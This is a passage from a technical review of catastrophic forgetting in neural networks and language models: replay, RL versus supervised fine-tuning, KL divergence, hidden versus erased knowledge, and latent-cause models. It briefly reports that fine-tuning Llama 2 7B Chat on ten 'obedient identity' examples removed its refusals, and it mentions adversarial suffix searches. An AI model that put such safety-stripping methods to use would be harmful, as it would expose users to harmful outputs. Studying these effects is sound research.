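The same conflict appears in the gradients, which are proportional to V − 0.9 and V − 0.1. These have opposite signs whenever V is between the two payoffs, so any step that reduces the error on one regime increases it on the other. EWC can't avoid this. If k is the strength of its protection, λF, the prediction settles at (0.1 + 0.9k)/(1 + k). Increasing k only moves the error from the old regime to the new one, with the prediction settling at 0.3 when k is a third, 0.5 when k is 1 and 0.7 when k is 3.

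The conflict disappears if the network also receives a context input c, which is 0 in the good regime and 1 in the bad one. If the prediction is w₀ + w₁c, then w₀ = 0.9 and w₁ = −0.8 give the correct prediction in both regimes, 0.9 in the good one and 0.1 in the bad one.

But training on one regime after the other may not produce those weights. Suppose the network starts with w₀ at 0.9 and w₁ at 0. Training in the bad regime lowers both by the same amount and stops when they reach 0.5 and −0.4. The network now predicts correctly in the bad regime, but it will predict 0.5 when the good one returns.

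McCloskey and Cohen observed this in their other 1989 experiment. Their network learned a list that paired each cue with a response, then a second list that paired the same cues with different responses. An extra input pattern indicated which list applied. The network learned both lists fully when they trained it on them together. When they trained it on the lists in sequence, it got almost nothing right on the first list at a point where people in a similar experiment still got about half right. When cued for the first list, it tended to give responses from the second.

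A shared network that faces contradictory feedback therefore needs both a context and protection against interference. Replay can protect it if each trial is stored with its context. Another solution, described in a later section, is to give each context its own module.

### How replay can bring back an outdated reward

In *Reward-Incremental Reinforcement Learning*, Denker and Gepperth tested what happens when the stored trials carry no such label. A simulated robot with a camera earned reward for approaching coloured cubes. It earned another 10 points for pushing a cube that could move, and lost points for bumping into one that couldn't. The red cube was fixed in the first task and movable in the third, but looked the same in both. Other cubes appeared in the remaining tasks. Each task lasted 5,000 steps, and the learners differed in how many past steps their replay buffers held.

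| Steps held in the buffer | Old rule, after the third task (best about 8) | New rule, after the third task (best about 18) | New rule, after the fourth task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.35 | 17.11 | 17.22 |
| 5,000 | −1.20 | 17.33 | 17.37 |
| 15,000 | 2.99 | 12.91 | 15.38 |
| 50,000 | 8.93 | 8.70 | 10.95 |

With the two small buffers, the robot learned to push the red cube and lost the old behaviour. With the largest buffer, it earned 8.70 under the new rule, about what it would get by approaching the cube and never pushing it. It had practised with the movable cube for 5,000 steps, but its training kept mixing in old records of penalised collisions.

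Each figure is an average of three runs, and some of the differences must be due to chance. Three tasks of 5,000 steps exactly fill the 15,000-step buffer, so after the third task it should have held as much experience from each task as the 50,000-step buffer did. Capacity therefore can't explain the gap between 12.91 and 8.70. The changes during the fourth task, which used a green cube, are more informative. By the end of that task, the 15,000-step buffer had discarded everything from the first task. When Denker and Gepperth made replay favour surprising experiences, the robot's score under the new rule rose during the fourth task from 8.71 to 16.35 with the 15,000-step buffer, but only from 10.45 to 13.11 with the 50,000-step buffer, which still held the old penalties.

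A small buffer doesn't solve the problem in general, because it discards everything old, including lessons that nothing has contradicted. Deleting only the outdated records would work better, but the learner would first have to identify them. Even then, deleting them would be a mistake if the red cube might later become fixed again.

### Training a model on its own answers

Developers usually adapt language models in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce a fixed set of correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. These answers are "on-policy" data because they come from the current model. Several groups have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

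In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions by each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As the language models improved at the new task, reinforcement learning left common-sense reasoning, general knowledge, programming and other old abilities nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached the same new skill only with large losses in these abilities, and the losses were steepest when the new task was mathematics. The researchers also compared the trained models' internal responses to unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the original model. On a scale where 1 means the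 same pattern of similarities between paragraphs, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) gives retention figures. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time, then tested them on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. The supervised models learned from a larger model's answers. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, and a negative loss means a slight improvement.

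| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
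| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Models did learn more from supervised training in the instruction-following task, which may explain part of the extra forgetting there. It can't explain the arithmetic results, where models learned far more from reinforcement learning without forgetting. Supervised training may also have left some abilities intact but harder to access, as the next section discusses. After supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, the Llama model's win rate in a conversation test fell from 41.6% to zero, which looks more like answering in the wrong style than losing the ability to converse.

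Both groups trace the advantage to the on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model that learned only from its own correct answers forgot about as little as one that was also penalised for wrong answers. A model that was penalised for wrong answers but took all its examples from elsewhere forgot about as much as one given ordinary supervised training. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that supervised training also caused little forgetting if the model generated fresh answers to train on at the start of each pass through the data. Using only answers from the model's original version did not work nearly as well.

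### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues go further and argue that a single number predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. It is the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

where the sum runs over possible answers y, averaged over questions from the new task. The value is zero if the model's answers haven't changed, and it becomes large when the trained model hardly ever gives answers that the original gave often.

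The idea was developed in a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so a network that spreads its answers equally over 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 is already right, and a reward for correctness would not change it. Supervised training might instead train it to answer 0 for every even number. If it then gave 0 a probability of 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each, the KL divergence would be about 2.1, with no gain in accuracy.

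When the networks were trained further on the digits alone, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much they forgot about clothing. The change in the weights, scaled by their importance as in EWC, accounted for 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would require the least KL divergence and trained networks on those. These networks forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the training method.

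Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across their small models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Within each task, reinforcement learning produced both the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting. But a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. After learning general knowledge from its own earlier answers, one Llama model had a divergence of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. When it learned from the larger model's answers instead, the divergence rose to 48.4 but the loss was only 28.9 points. KL divergence predicted forgetting even less well across tasks. The same model reached a divergence of 70.6 when it learned arithmetic puzzles by reinforcement, yet lost no points on other tasks.

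The two percentages aren't directly comparable. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, while Chen, Razin and colleagues measured a straight-line correlation on pooled tasks and estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Still, the counterexample within a single task shows that the rule isn't exact. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also calls output divergence an incomplete predictor, and finds that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits of a three-billion-parameter model.

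Luo and colleagues offer a reason for the mismatch. Forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks, so the divergence that matters is the one on old questions. Divergence on new questions can stand in for it only when the two sets are similar. They prove that the fall in expected reward on an old task is at most

B √(HD/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H the maximum answer length in tokens (words or parts of words) and D the average divergence per token on the old task. This supports their choice of measure, but the limit is loose. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and a divergence of just 0.001 per token, it still allows a fall of 71% of the full range.

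Developers often add a KL divergence penalty, calculated on the current task, to reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that removing it usually made little difference to forgetting, and *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports only a modest effect.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting. Luo and colleagues picked five recent tasks that were likely to be unfamiliar to their model and trained it on them one after another. With supervised training, average accuracy fell from 62.8%, measured just after the model learned each task, to 40.3% after it had trained on all five. Two forms of reinforcement learning led to smaller but still substantial drops, from 59.3% to 48.5% and from 70.1% to 55.9%.

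None of these experiments reversed the feedback on an old task. The digit task had many correct solutions, some of them close to what the network already did. If the reward had changed to favour odd labels for even numbers, every good solution would have been far from the old behaviour, and a small divergence would have meant that the network had failed to learn. The network would also have had to produce an odd label before it could be rewarded for one. In a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, reinforcement learning too began to cause forgetting as the target moved further from what the learner already did. Low forgetting on added tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well these methods work when new feedback contradicts old feedback.

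### The argument from scale

Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that research on forgetting focused for too long on small networks trained from scratch. Developers train large language models in stages on very different data, starting with a huge body of text, then selected examples, then rewards of various kinds. This wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Lampinen attributes its success largely to the models' size and to pretraining, the long initial stage on broad data. Wider networks forget less, partly because their gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular. Pretrained networks forget less than new ones, and this advantage grows with network size.

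The dot product from earlier in this section explains why width could help. Two random directions among d weights have a typical cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.1 for a hundred weights and 0.0001 for a hundred million. Real gradients aren't random, so Hu and colleagues measured the overlap in their robot models, scoring from 0 to 1 how strongly the old tasks depended on the directions in which new training moved the weights. The score was 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in a network of 12 million parameters.

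How much the large model forgot also depended on how it was trained. Hu and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a compact set of adjustments to them. With this combination, performance on each task fell by only 0.3 points after the model had learned it. The drop was 40.9 points without LoRA, and 78.7 points when they used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. The small network finished with a success rate of 13.1%, far below where it had started.

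Other evidence on model size is mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that larger models keep more of their safety and helpfulness as fine-tuning moves them away from their starting point. But when Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their supervised training on science questions with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, they found the same trade-off between new and old skills at each size, although the larger models started out more capable. Lampinen's point about training in stages is also limited, because developers choose and mix their data partly to avoid such losses. It shows that developers can keep interference manageable, but not that large models are free of it, which Lampinen doesn't claim.

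Making a model larger also doesn't resolve the contradiction between two regimes unless the input reveals which one applies. Hu and colleagues' robot received a written instruction for every task, so it never had to infer which task it was doing. A larger model may be better at detecting faint clues about the regime, but if there are none, its best answer for the light is still 0.5.

Lampinen thinks the main unsolved problem is getting earlier lessons to speed up later ones. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks but don't reliably learn new fields that efficiently. They can often learn a task from examples in a prompt, but developers have no general method for carrying that learning into later conversations. Developers can have a model write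 notes, retrieve documents or train on its own summaries, but a prompt can hold only a limited number of notes, and developers can't retrain a model on everything it encounters.

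## Whether forgotten knowledge is erased or hidden

The experiments in the last section mostly measured forgetting by how much worse a network did on its old tasks. That drop doesn't show whether later training erased the old skill or only cut off access to it. A developer has to teach an erased skill again from the start, but may be able to restore access to a hidden one with a few examples or a different prompt.

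Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, use a formula that makes the difference precise. Suppose that an instruction i activates one of a model's abilities c, which then produces a response r. The probability of the response is

P(r | i) = Σ p(r | c) p(c | i)

where the sum runs over the model's abilities. Overwriting lowers p(r | c), the chance that the right ability produces the right response. Loss of access lowers p(c | i), the chance that the instruction activates that ability. If p(c | i) falls from 0.9 to 0.2 while the ability itself stays perfect, and no other ability gives the right response, accuracy falls from 90% to 20% although the model has lost no skill.

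### Four tests and what they can prove

Overwriting and loss of access predict different results in four kinds of test.

| Test | Overwriting predicts | Loss of access predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Old answers return only if the prompt supplies them | Some uninformative prompt brings old answers back |
| Probe the internal activations | The activations no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones | The activations still distinguish them |
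| Retrain briefly on part of the old material | The rest of the material does not return | The rest returns too |
| Reverse part of the weight update | Old answers return only as the new learning disappears | Old answers return while much of the new learning stays |

If one of these tests fails to recover the forgotten knowledge, that is only weak evidence that it was erased, because another method might still recover it. A successful recovery is more informative, but it can be misleading in a different way for each test.

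If changing only the prompt recovers a forgotten answer, the answer must come from the unchanged weights or from the new prompt. The recovery shows that the knowledge survived in the weights only if the prompt did not reveal any of the answer. That is hard to guarantee when a researcher has searched for a prompt that produces the right answer, because the search uses the answer and may put information about it into the prompt.

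A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read answers from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing a question. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the relevant information, but the network may not be able to use it. Because the probe learns from labelled examples, it may also have learned the task itself from general features of the text. To check this, a researcher can train the same probe on a network that never learned the task.

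Brief retraining gives strong evidence about arbitrary facts, because one invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's. It gives weaker evidence about skills, because practice on some arithmetic problems helps with others, as it did in Hetherington and Seidenberg's network.

To reverse part of an update, the researcher needs a copy of the weights from before the new training. Subtracting the whole change would prove nothing, because it would just restore the old network, which already had the old knowledge. The test is informative if removing a small part of the change recovers the old knowledge and removing a random part of the same size doesn't. The edited network should also perform better on the old material than the unedited network did at the point during the new training when it performed equally well on the new material.

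### When a different prompt brings answers back

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan, 2024) develops the idea that fine-tuning changes which ability a model uses. On this account, a model implicitly infers its task from the prompt and applies the matching ability. Fine-tuning biases this inference towards tasks like those in the new data, so other abilities go unused. A different prompt can then restore an ability the model seemed to have lost.

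The belief calculation for the light shows how this could work. If fine-tuning has lowered the probability of the old task to 0.2, its odds are one to four. A prompt that is 36 times as likely under the old task as under the new one would, without changing the weights, raise those odds to nine to one and bring the probability back to 0.9.

Sun and colleagues objected that the support for this account came from synthetic data and small networks, with no direct evidence from large language models on natural text. They trained five models, with between half a billion and 13 billion parameters, on 15 text-classification tasks in sequence. By the end, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 30 points from its best, and Llama 2 13B's by 14. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, a model that had just learned to sort questions by topic replied "Health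 and Wellness".

The models had learned to write out their reasoning before answering, so Sun and colleagues first supplied the start of a correct line of reasoning. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2 13B regained its old accuracy when given the first 40% of the reasoning, and Mistral-7B when given the first 60%. But these openings often revealed the answer. GPT-4o, judging a sample, found the key information in 27% of openings at the 40% length and 76% at the 60% length. At the 20% length, where only 6% of openings revealed the answer, accuracy recovered partially.

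They then looked for meaningless suffixes. For each task, they took 100 questions that a model had once answered correctly and now got wrong. They searched for a separate suffix for each question, using a method that other researchers had developed for attacking language models. The method swaps tokens in the suffix to make a chosen text more likely. In one version, the chosen text stated the correct answer, and in two others it was the first fifth of a line of reasoning. The resulting suffixes were strings of exclamation marks and stray words. With them, the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and Mistral-7B got every MNLI question right.

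Sun and colleagues conclude that the models had kept their abilities and call the effect pseudo-forgetting. They attribute it to the models relying less on the instruction while writing their reasoning, which they estimated from the attention layers. The 90% figure overstates the evidence, because a search that can push a model towards a chosen text might also push it towards a correct answer it never knew, especially when the task has only two or three possible answers. The searches aimed at the start of the reasoning are more convincing, since those openings rarely contain the answer. But Sun and colleagues don't report running the search on a model that had never learned the tasks or aiming it at wrong answers, so it isn't clear how much recovery the search could produce by itself.

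The suffixes brought back the right answers but little of the models' original reasoning. On MNLI, the reasoning's word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 after forgetting and 0.29 with a suffix. Replaying old examples raised it to 0.44.

### A probe after deliberate forgetting

In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) tried to make a model forget tasks it had learned. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each of 21 two-choice tasks, then trained it on the same questions with randomly chosen answers. This resembles feedback that contradicts earlier feedback more closely than Sun and colleagues' experiment does, although random answers give the model no new rule to learn.

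The effect varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on new examples fell to 50%, no better than guessing, on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but stayed at 86% on easy science questions. Linear probes still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, even on tasks where the model's answers were no better than chance.

The probes did about as well on the original model, before any fine-tuning. So they show that random labels left most of the pretrained model's relevant features intact. They can't show whether anything the model learned during fine-tuning survived, because they work about as well without it.

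### Retraining on half of the old questions

Invented facts allow a cleaner test because the researcher knows when the model learned them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) created 200,000 fictional people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and finally to answer questions about 20,000 people absent from the earlier training.

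In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each on one pass through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies from the end of training still scored 96%. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero, so this is strong evidence that nearly all of them survived. The test doesn't show how little retraining would have been enough, because half of the old questions is a lot of data.

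Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. By this they mean that the model still had the knowledge but had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as learning the old questions had, which suggests that those steps mainly undid the old way of answering. Later steps moved the weights in quite different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input.

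The researchers therefore froze the bottom layers and the input embeddings, which are the codes that represent each token. The table compares this method with others by the percentage of questions answered correctly at the end. Each result comes from a version that reached at least 99% on the new questions.

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5 | 99.9 |
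| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Freezing seven layers and stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |

Freezing required no stored old data and did four times as well as no protection, but more than half of the old answers were still missing. Subtracting part of the weight change did even worse. Retraining recovered 96%, so a researcher who had tried only the subtraction would have wrongly concluded that most of the facts were gone.

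Zheng and colleagues report a similar collapse in a model's safety training. Llama 2 7B Chat resisted all the harmful requests in a standard test, but after they trained it on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity, it resisted none. Training it on another ten examples, which paired harmful requests with refusals, raised the share it resisted to about 99%. The original safety training may have survived, since ten examples seem too few to rebuild such extensive training. But refusal is a simple pattern, and a model with no safety training might have learned it just as quickly.

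Freezing six layers during the identity training cut the rate of successful harmful requests from 99.8% to 1.2%. But when a larger model learned ten sets of edited facts in turn, freezing six layers lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%, while freezing one layer after the first set raised it to 70.9%. Freezing more layers protects old behaviour but leaves less of the network free to learn.

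### Old facts that return without retraining

Zheng and colleagues had to show the model old questions to recover most of its old answers. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a case where old answers partly return while the network trains only on new facts.

They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on two sets of 2,000 fictional people, A and B. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers in half, then gave people in A answers from one half and people in B answers from the other. For example, everyone in A might come from Boston, Leeds or Nairobi, and everyone in B from Lima, Oslo or Perth.

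Once the network knew all these facts, the researchers fine-tuned it on facts about 500 new people. In one run, the new people formed set C, whose answers came from both halves. In another, they formed set B′, whose answers came only from B's half. Neither set repeated or contradicted an old fact.

Training on C caused a slow, steady loss of both A and B. Training on B′ hardly affected B at first, but A went through three phases:

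1. In the collapse, recall of A dropped sharply, before the network had learned most of the new facts.
2. In the recovery, much of A returned as the network learned B′, although A never reappeared in training.
3. In the erosion, recall of A declined again, slowly and without recovering.

The main network lacked the feedforward layers that most language models have, and its recall of A fell to 12%. In a version with those layers, recall fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% and then gradually declined to 75%.

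At the lowest point of the main network's collapse, the network still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts in A. It still distinguished between the people in A, but it now ranked answers from the other half higher.

The collapse lasted until the network had learned enough of the new facts. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the lowest point moved from step 34 to step 100, but each time the network had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then.

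### How a shared shift hides old facts

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much smaller model. Each fact i has a key, a vector that stands for the subject of the question:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

The vector μ is the same for every fact, e_i is random and specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer of weights turns the key into a hidden state, h_i = W₁k_i, and a normalization step rescales it to a fixed length. A second layer then scores every possible answer.

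When training on a new fact b changes W₁, it also moves the hidden state of every old fact whose key overlaps with b's. This is the gradient interference of the last section. In a high-dimensional space, the random parts of two keys barely overlap, so any two keys have a dot product of about α. Every old hidden state h_a therefore moves in nearly the same direction and at nearly the same speed:

dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄

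Here δ̄ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their hidden states. This average is large with B′ because the network initially spreads its predictions over both halves, and every new fact pushes it towards the same half. With C, the pushes largely cancel.

Suppose that, for a person from A, the network scores Boston, the correct answer, at 5, Leeds at 3 and Lima at 2. If the shared shift adds 4 to the score of every answer in B's half, Lima rises to 6 and the network answers incorrectly. Boston still leads Leeds by 2, and subtracting 4 from the scores in B's half would restore the right answer.

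The shift later retreats because of normalization. A hidden state can be split into a shared part of length s and an individual part of length σ. Rescaling the state to length 1 gives the individual part a length of σ/√(s² + σ²). If σ is 1, this length falls from 1 at s = 0 to 0.71 at s = 1 and 0.32 at s = 3. A growing shift therefore weakens what distinguishes one fact from another.

At first this helps with the new facts, because their individual parts point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, those parts point to the right answers, and weakening them raises the loss. Training then reduces the shift, for old and new facts alike. Palit and colleagues derive an approximate equation for the process:

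ds/dt = α√d σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here, d is the number of hidden units. The term γ_sh measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current guesses, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts. Early on, γ_sh is positive and γ_ind is negative, so s grows. Later, γ_sh is close to zero and γ_ind turns positive, so s shrinks. Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term to reverse the shift, and in the simulations the old facts never recovered.

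The erosion comes instead from slight overlaps between the random parts of the keys, which make each new fact change each old one a little, in its own way. These small changes accumulate, and no term in the equations reverses them. When the small model got an eroded fact wrong, it gave the answer for the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer for a randomly chosen new fact.

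Removing the shared part of the change to W₁ raised recall of A at its lowest point from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall only from 55% to 91%, because individual facts had begun to erode. In another run, Palit and colleagues blocked the shared shift throughout training. This prevented the collapse in recall of A caused by lost access, but did not stop the slower damage to individual facts. After 5,000 steps, recall was 45% with the block and 51% without it.

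Replaying 16 of the 128 facts in A had a similarly uneven effect on the other 112. It raised their lowest recall from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Replaying a few old examples can counter a shift that all the old facts share, but not the damage specific to facts that the learner doesn't replay.

These results also count against judging erasure by how far the activations move. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, classifies forgetting as true when a model's internal representations have moved more than a set distance. A large shared shift could exceed that distance while leaving the old facts recoverable.

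### Removing one direction from each weight update

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. They used 422 old facts from a standard collection, all with prompts that didn't contain the answer. The model recalled 87% of these facts before fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned it on either the manufacturers of real products or the randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages of invented people. In both cases, the new answers began with different tokens from the old answers.

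In a pretrained model, nobody knows the shared direction in advance. The researchers estimated it from the change in each weight matrix since fine-tuning began, ΔW = W(t) − W(0). Singular value decomposition writes such a matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with one input direction v, one output direction u and a strength σ (a different quantity from the length σ above). They removed the strongest part,

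W(t) − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

from each of 112 matrices and tested the edited model, then put the original weights back before training continued. If the shared shift dominates the update, this part should carry much of it. The table gives the percentage of facts recalled.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, after removal | New facts, as trained | New facts, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
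| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

The removed parts made up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. Removing random parts of the same size did not change recall of the old facts.

The edit also made the model lose many of its new facts, so it could simply have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared the edited model with the unedited model at points in training where both knew the same share of the new facts. With real products, when both knew 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%. When both knew 66% of the new facts, the figures were 79% and 72%. The edit therefore recovered knowledge that the training run had hidden, although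 the advantage narrowed as training went on.

With invented people, recall of the old facts partly recovered during training, but with real products it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, as a car model helps predict the carmaker. The shared direction would therefore stay useful for the new facts, and training would not remove it. This explanation is tentative because the two kinds of facts differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model. If it is right, old knowledge can stay hidden for as long as the new training lasts.

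### Why surviving knowledge does not imply a new context

Old knowledge can survive without a separate context, so these results aren't evidence that the networks stored the new lesson in one and left the old lesson intact.

Knowledge that a network seems to have forgotten can be hidden rather than erased. Suppose a network predicts a reward of l + b after a light and m + b after a bell, where l is 0.4, m is −0.4 and the shared bias b is 0.5. It correctly predicts 0.9 for the light and 0.1 for the bell. It then trains on many other cues that are never rewarded, and b falls to 0. The prediction for the light drops to 0.4, although the light's reward hasn't changed and the network has had no new trials with it. Resetting b to 0.5 restores both old predictions. The knowledge survived in l and m, but the network never estimated whether conditions had changed.

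Palit and colleagues' small model works in much the same way. It has no variable for the current regime, and the shared shift moves the hidden states of old and new facts together. The facts in A stayed true throughout, so a learner that inferred a change in them would have been mistaken. Normalization and the errors on B′ brought the old answers back, not recognition of a familiar situation, and the network received no examples from A during that time.

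Kotha and colleagues' account is closer to context inference because, in their view, a model uses the prompt to infer which task it faces. But a model can favour the new task because fine-tuning contained many examples of it, without detecting that an old rule has stopped applying. The suffixes in Sun and colleagues' experiment are even weaker evidence of context inference, because a search that already had the target text selected them and they contain no information about a regime.

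Stronger evidence would come from teaching a network different answers to the same question in two regimes. If the network had formed a context for each regime, cues from the old one should bring back the old answer without further training, and learning in the new one should leave the old answer intact. None of these experiments included such a conflict, and in Palit and colleagues' networks the old facts kept eroding during training on the new ones.

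## Latent-cause models: inferring when to start a new memory

A latent-cause model gives the learner a variable for the current regime, which the networks in the last section lacked. The learner groups its trials by the hidden cause that probably produced them and keeps a separate estimate for each cause, so it has to infer whether new feedback comes from a familiar cause or a new one.

Psychologists built most of these models to explain extinction, the fading of a learned response when its cue keeps appearing without the expected outcome. The response often returns in a new place or after a delay, which would be hard to explain if the animal had unlearned the link between cue and outcome.

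### How the learner handles one trial

Each trial involves four steps:

1. The learner gives each known cause, and one possible new cause, a prior probability based on earlier trials.
2. It works out the likelihood, which is how probable the current experience would be under each cause.
3. It multiplies the two and divides by the total, which gives the posterior probability of each cause.
4. It updates each cause's estimates in proportion to that cause's posterior probability.

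For the first step, many models use the Chinese restaurant process. If the learner has seen n trials and assigned n_k of them to cause k, the prior probabilities are

P(old cause k) = n_k / (n + α)

P(new cause) = α / (n + α)

The name comes from an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables, where each customer tends to join a crowded table but sometimes starts a new one. Customers represent trials and tables represent causes. The constant α sets how readily the learner expects new causes. At α = 0, the learner attributes every trial to one cause, and as α approaches infinity, it assigns each trial its own cause.

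For the fourth step, Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, use a version of the single-number learner's rule. Each cause has its own estimate V_k, and q_k is the posterior probability of that cause:

V_k ← V_k + a q_k (r − V_k)

A cause with a posterior near zero hardly changes, so what the model learned earlier under that cause is preserved. If the learner allows only one cause, q is always 1 and the rule reduces to the single-number rule.

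### One omission after twenty trials

Suppose the light has come on in 20 trials, the learner has assigned them all to one cause, and α is 1. The old cause then has prior probability 20/21, and a new cause has 1/21. As in the run-length example, the learner starts with a flat prior, in which every payoff is equally likely, so an omission has probability 1/2 under a new cause. Under a cause with m omissions in 20 trials, the next omission has probability (m + 1)/22.

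If all 20 trials brought a reward, that probability is 1/22. After one omission, the probability of a new cause is

(1/21 × 1/2) / (1/21 × 1/2 + 20/21 × 1/22) ≈ 0.35

If only 18 brought a reward, the old cause gives an omission a probability of 3/22, and the same calculation gives about 0.15.

The new cause explains the omission equally well in both cases, but a history with two omissions makes a third one three times as likely under the old cause. Noisy reward therefore makes a real change harder to recognise, because the learner already has an explanation for the outcomes that would reveal it.

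The likelihood can cover more than reward. *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (Gershman, Blei and Niv, 2010) describes each trial by its reward, its cue and the box the animal is in, and multiplies the three probabilities. Suppose there are three possible boxes and all 20 rewarded trials took place in box A. With flat priors on all three features, the probability of a new cause after one unrewarded trial in box A is about 10%, because the familiar light and box both make the old cause more likely. If that trial happens in box B instead, the probability is 69%. A change of surroundings can therefore start a new memory well before the rewards alone would.

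### Why many models favour the most recent cause

The Chinese restaurant process ignores the order of trials. It treats twenty rewards followed by twenty omissions the same as those forty outcomes shuffled together, and a single cause that produces reward half the time explains the shuffled version well. A learner that observes only whether reward follows the light may therefore never separate the rewarded phase from the unrewarded one.

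One remedy is to assume that causes persist. With probability ρ the last cause stays active, and otherwise the learner draws a cause from the Chinese restaurant process. The prior probability of the last cause then becomes

ρ + (1 − ρ) n_k / (n + α)

and those of all the others shrink by a factor of 1 − ρ. Pisupati and colleagues apply this rule one level up, to contexts that each contain their own mixture of causes. The table applies it directly to the causes of the light's payoffs, with ρ = 0.9 and α = 1. It gives the percentage probability that the latest omission came from a cause other than the original one, after summing over every possible way to sort the omissions.

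| Omissions in a row | Plain, 20 of 20 rewarded | Plain, 18 of 20 rewarded | Persistent, 20 of 20 rewarded | Persistent, 18 of 20 rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
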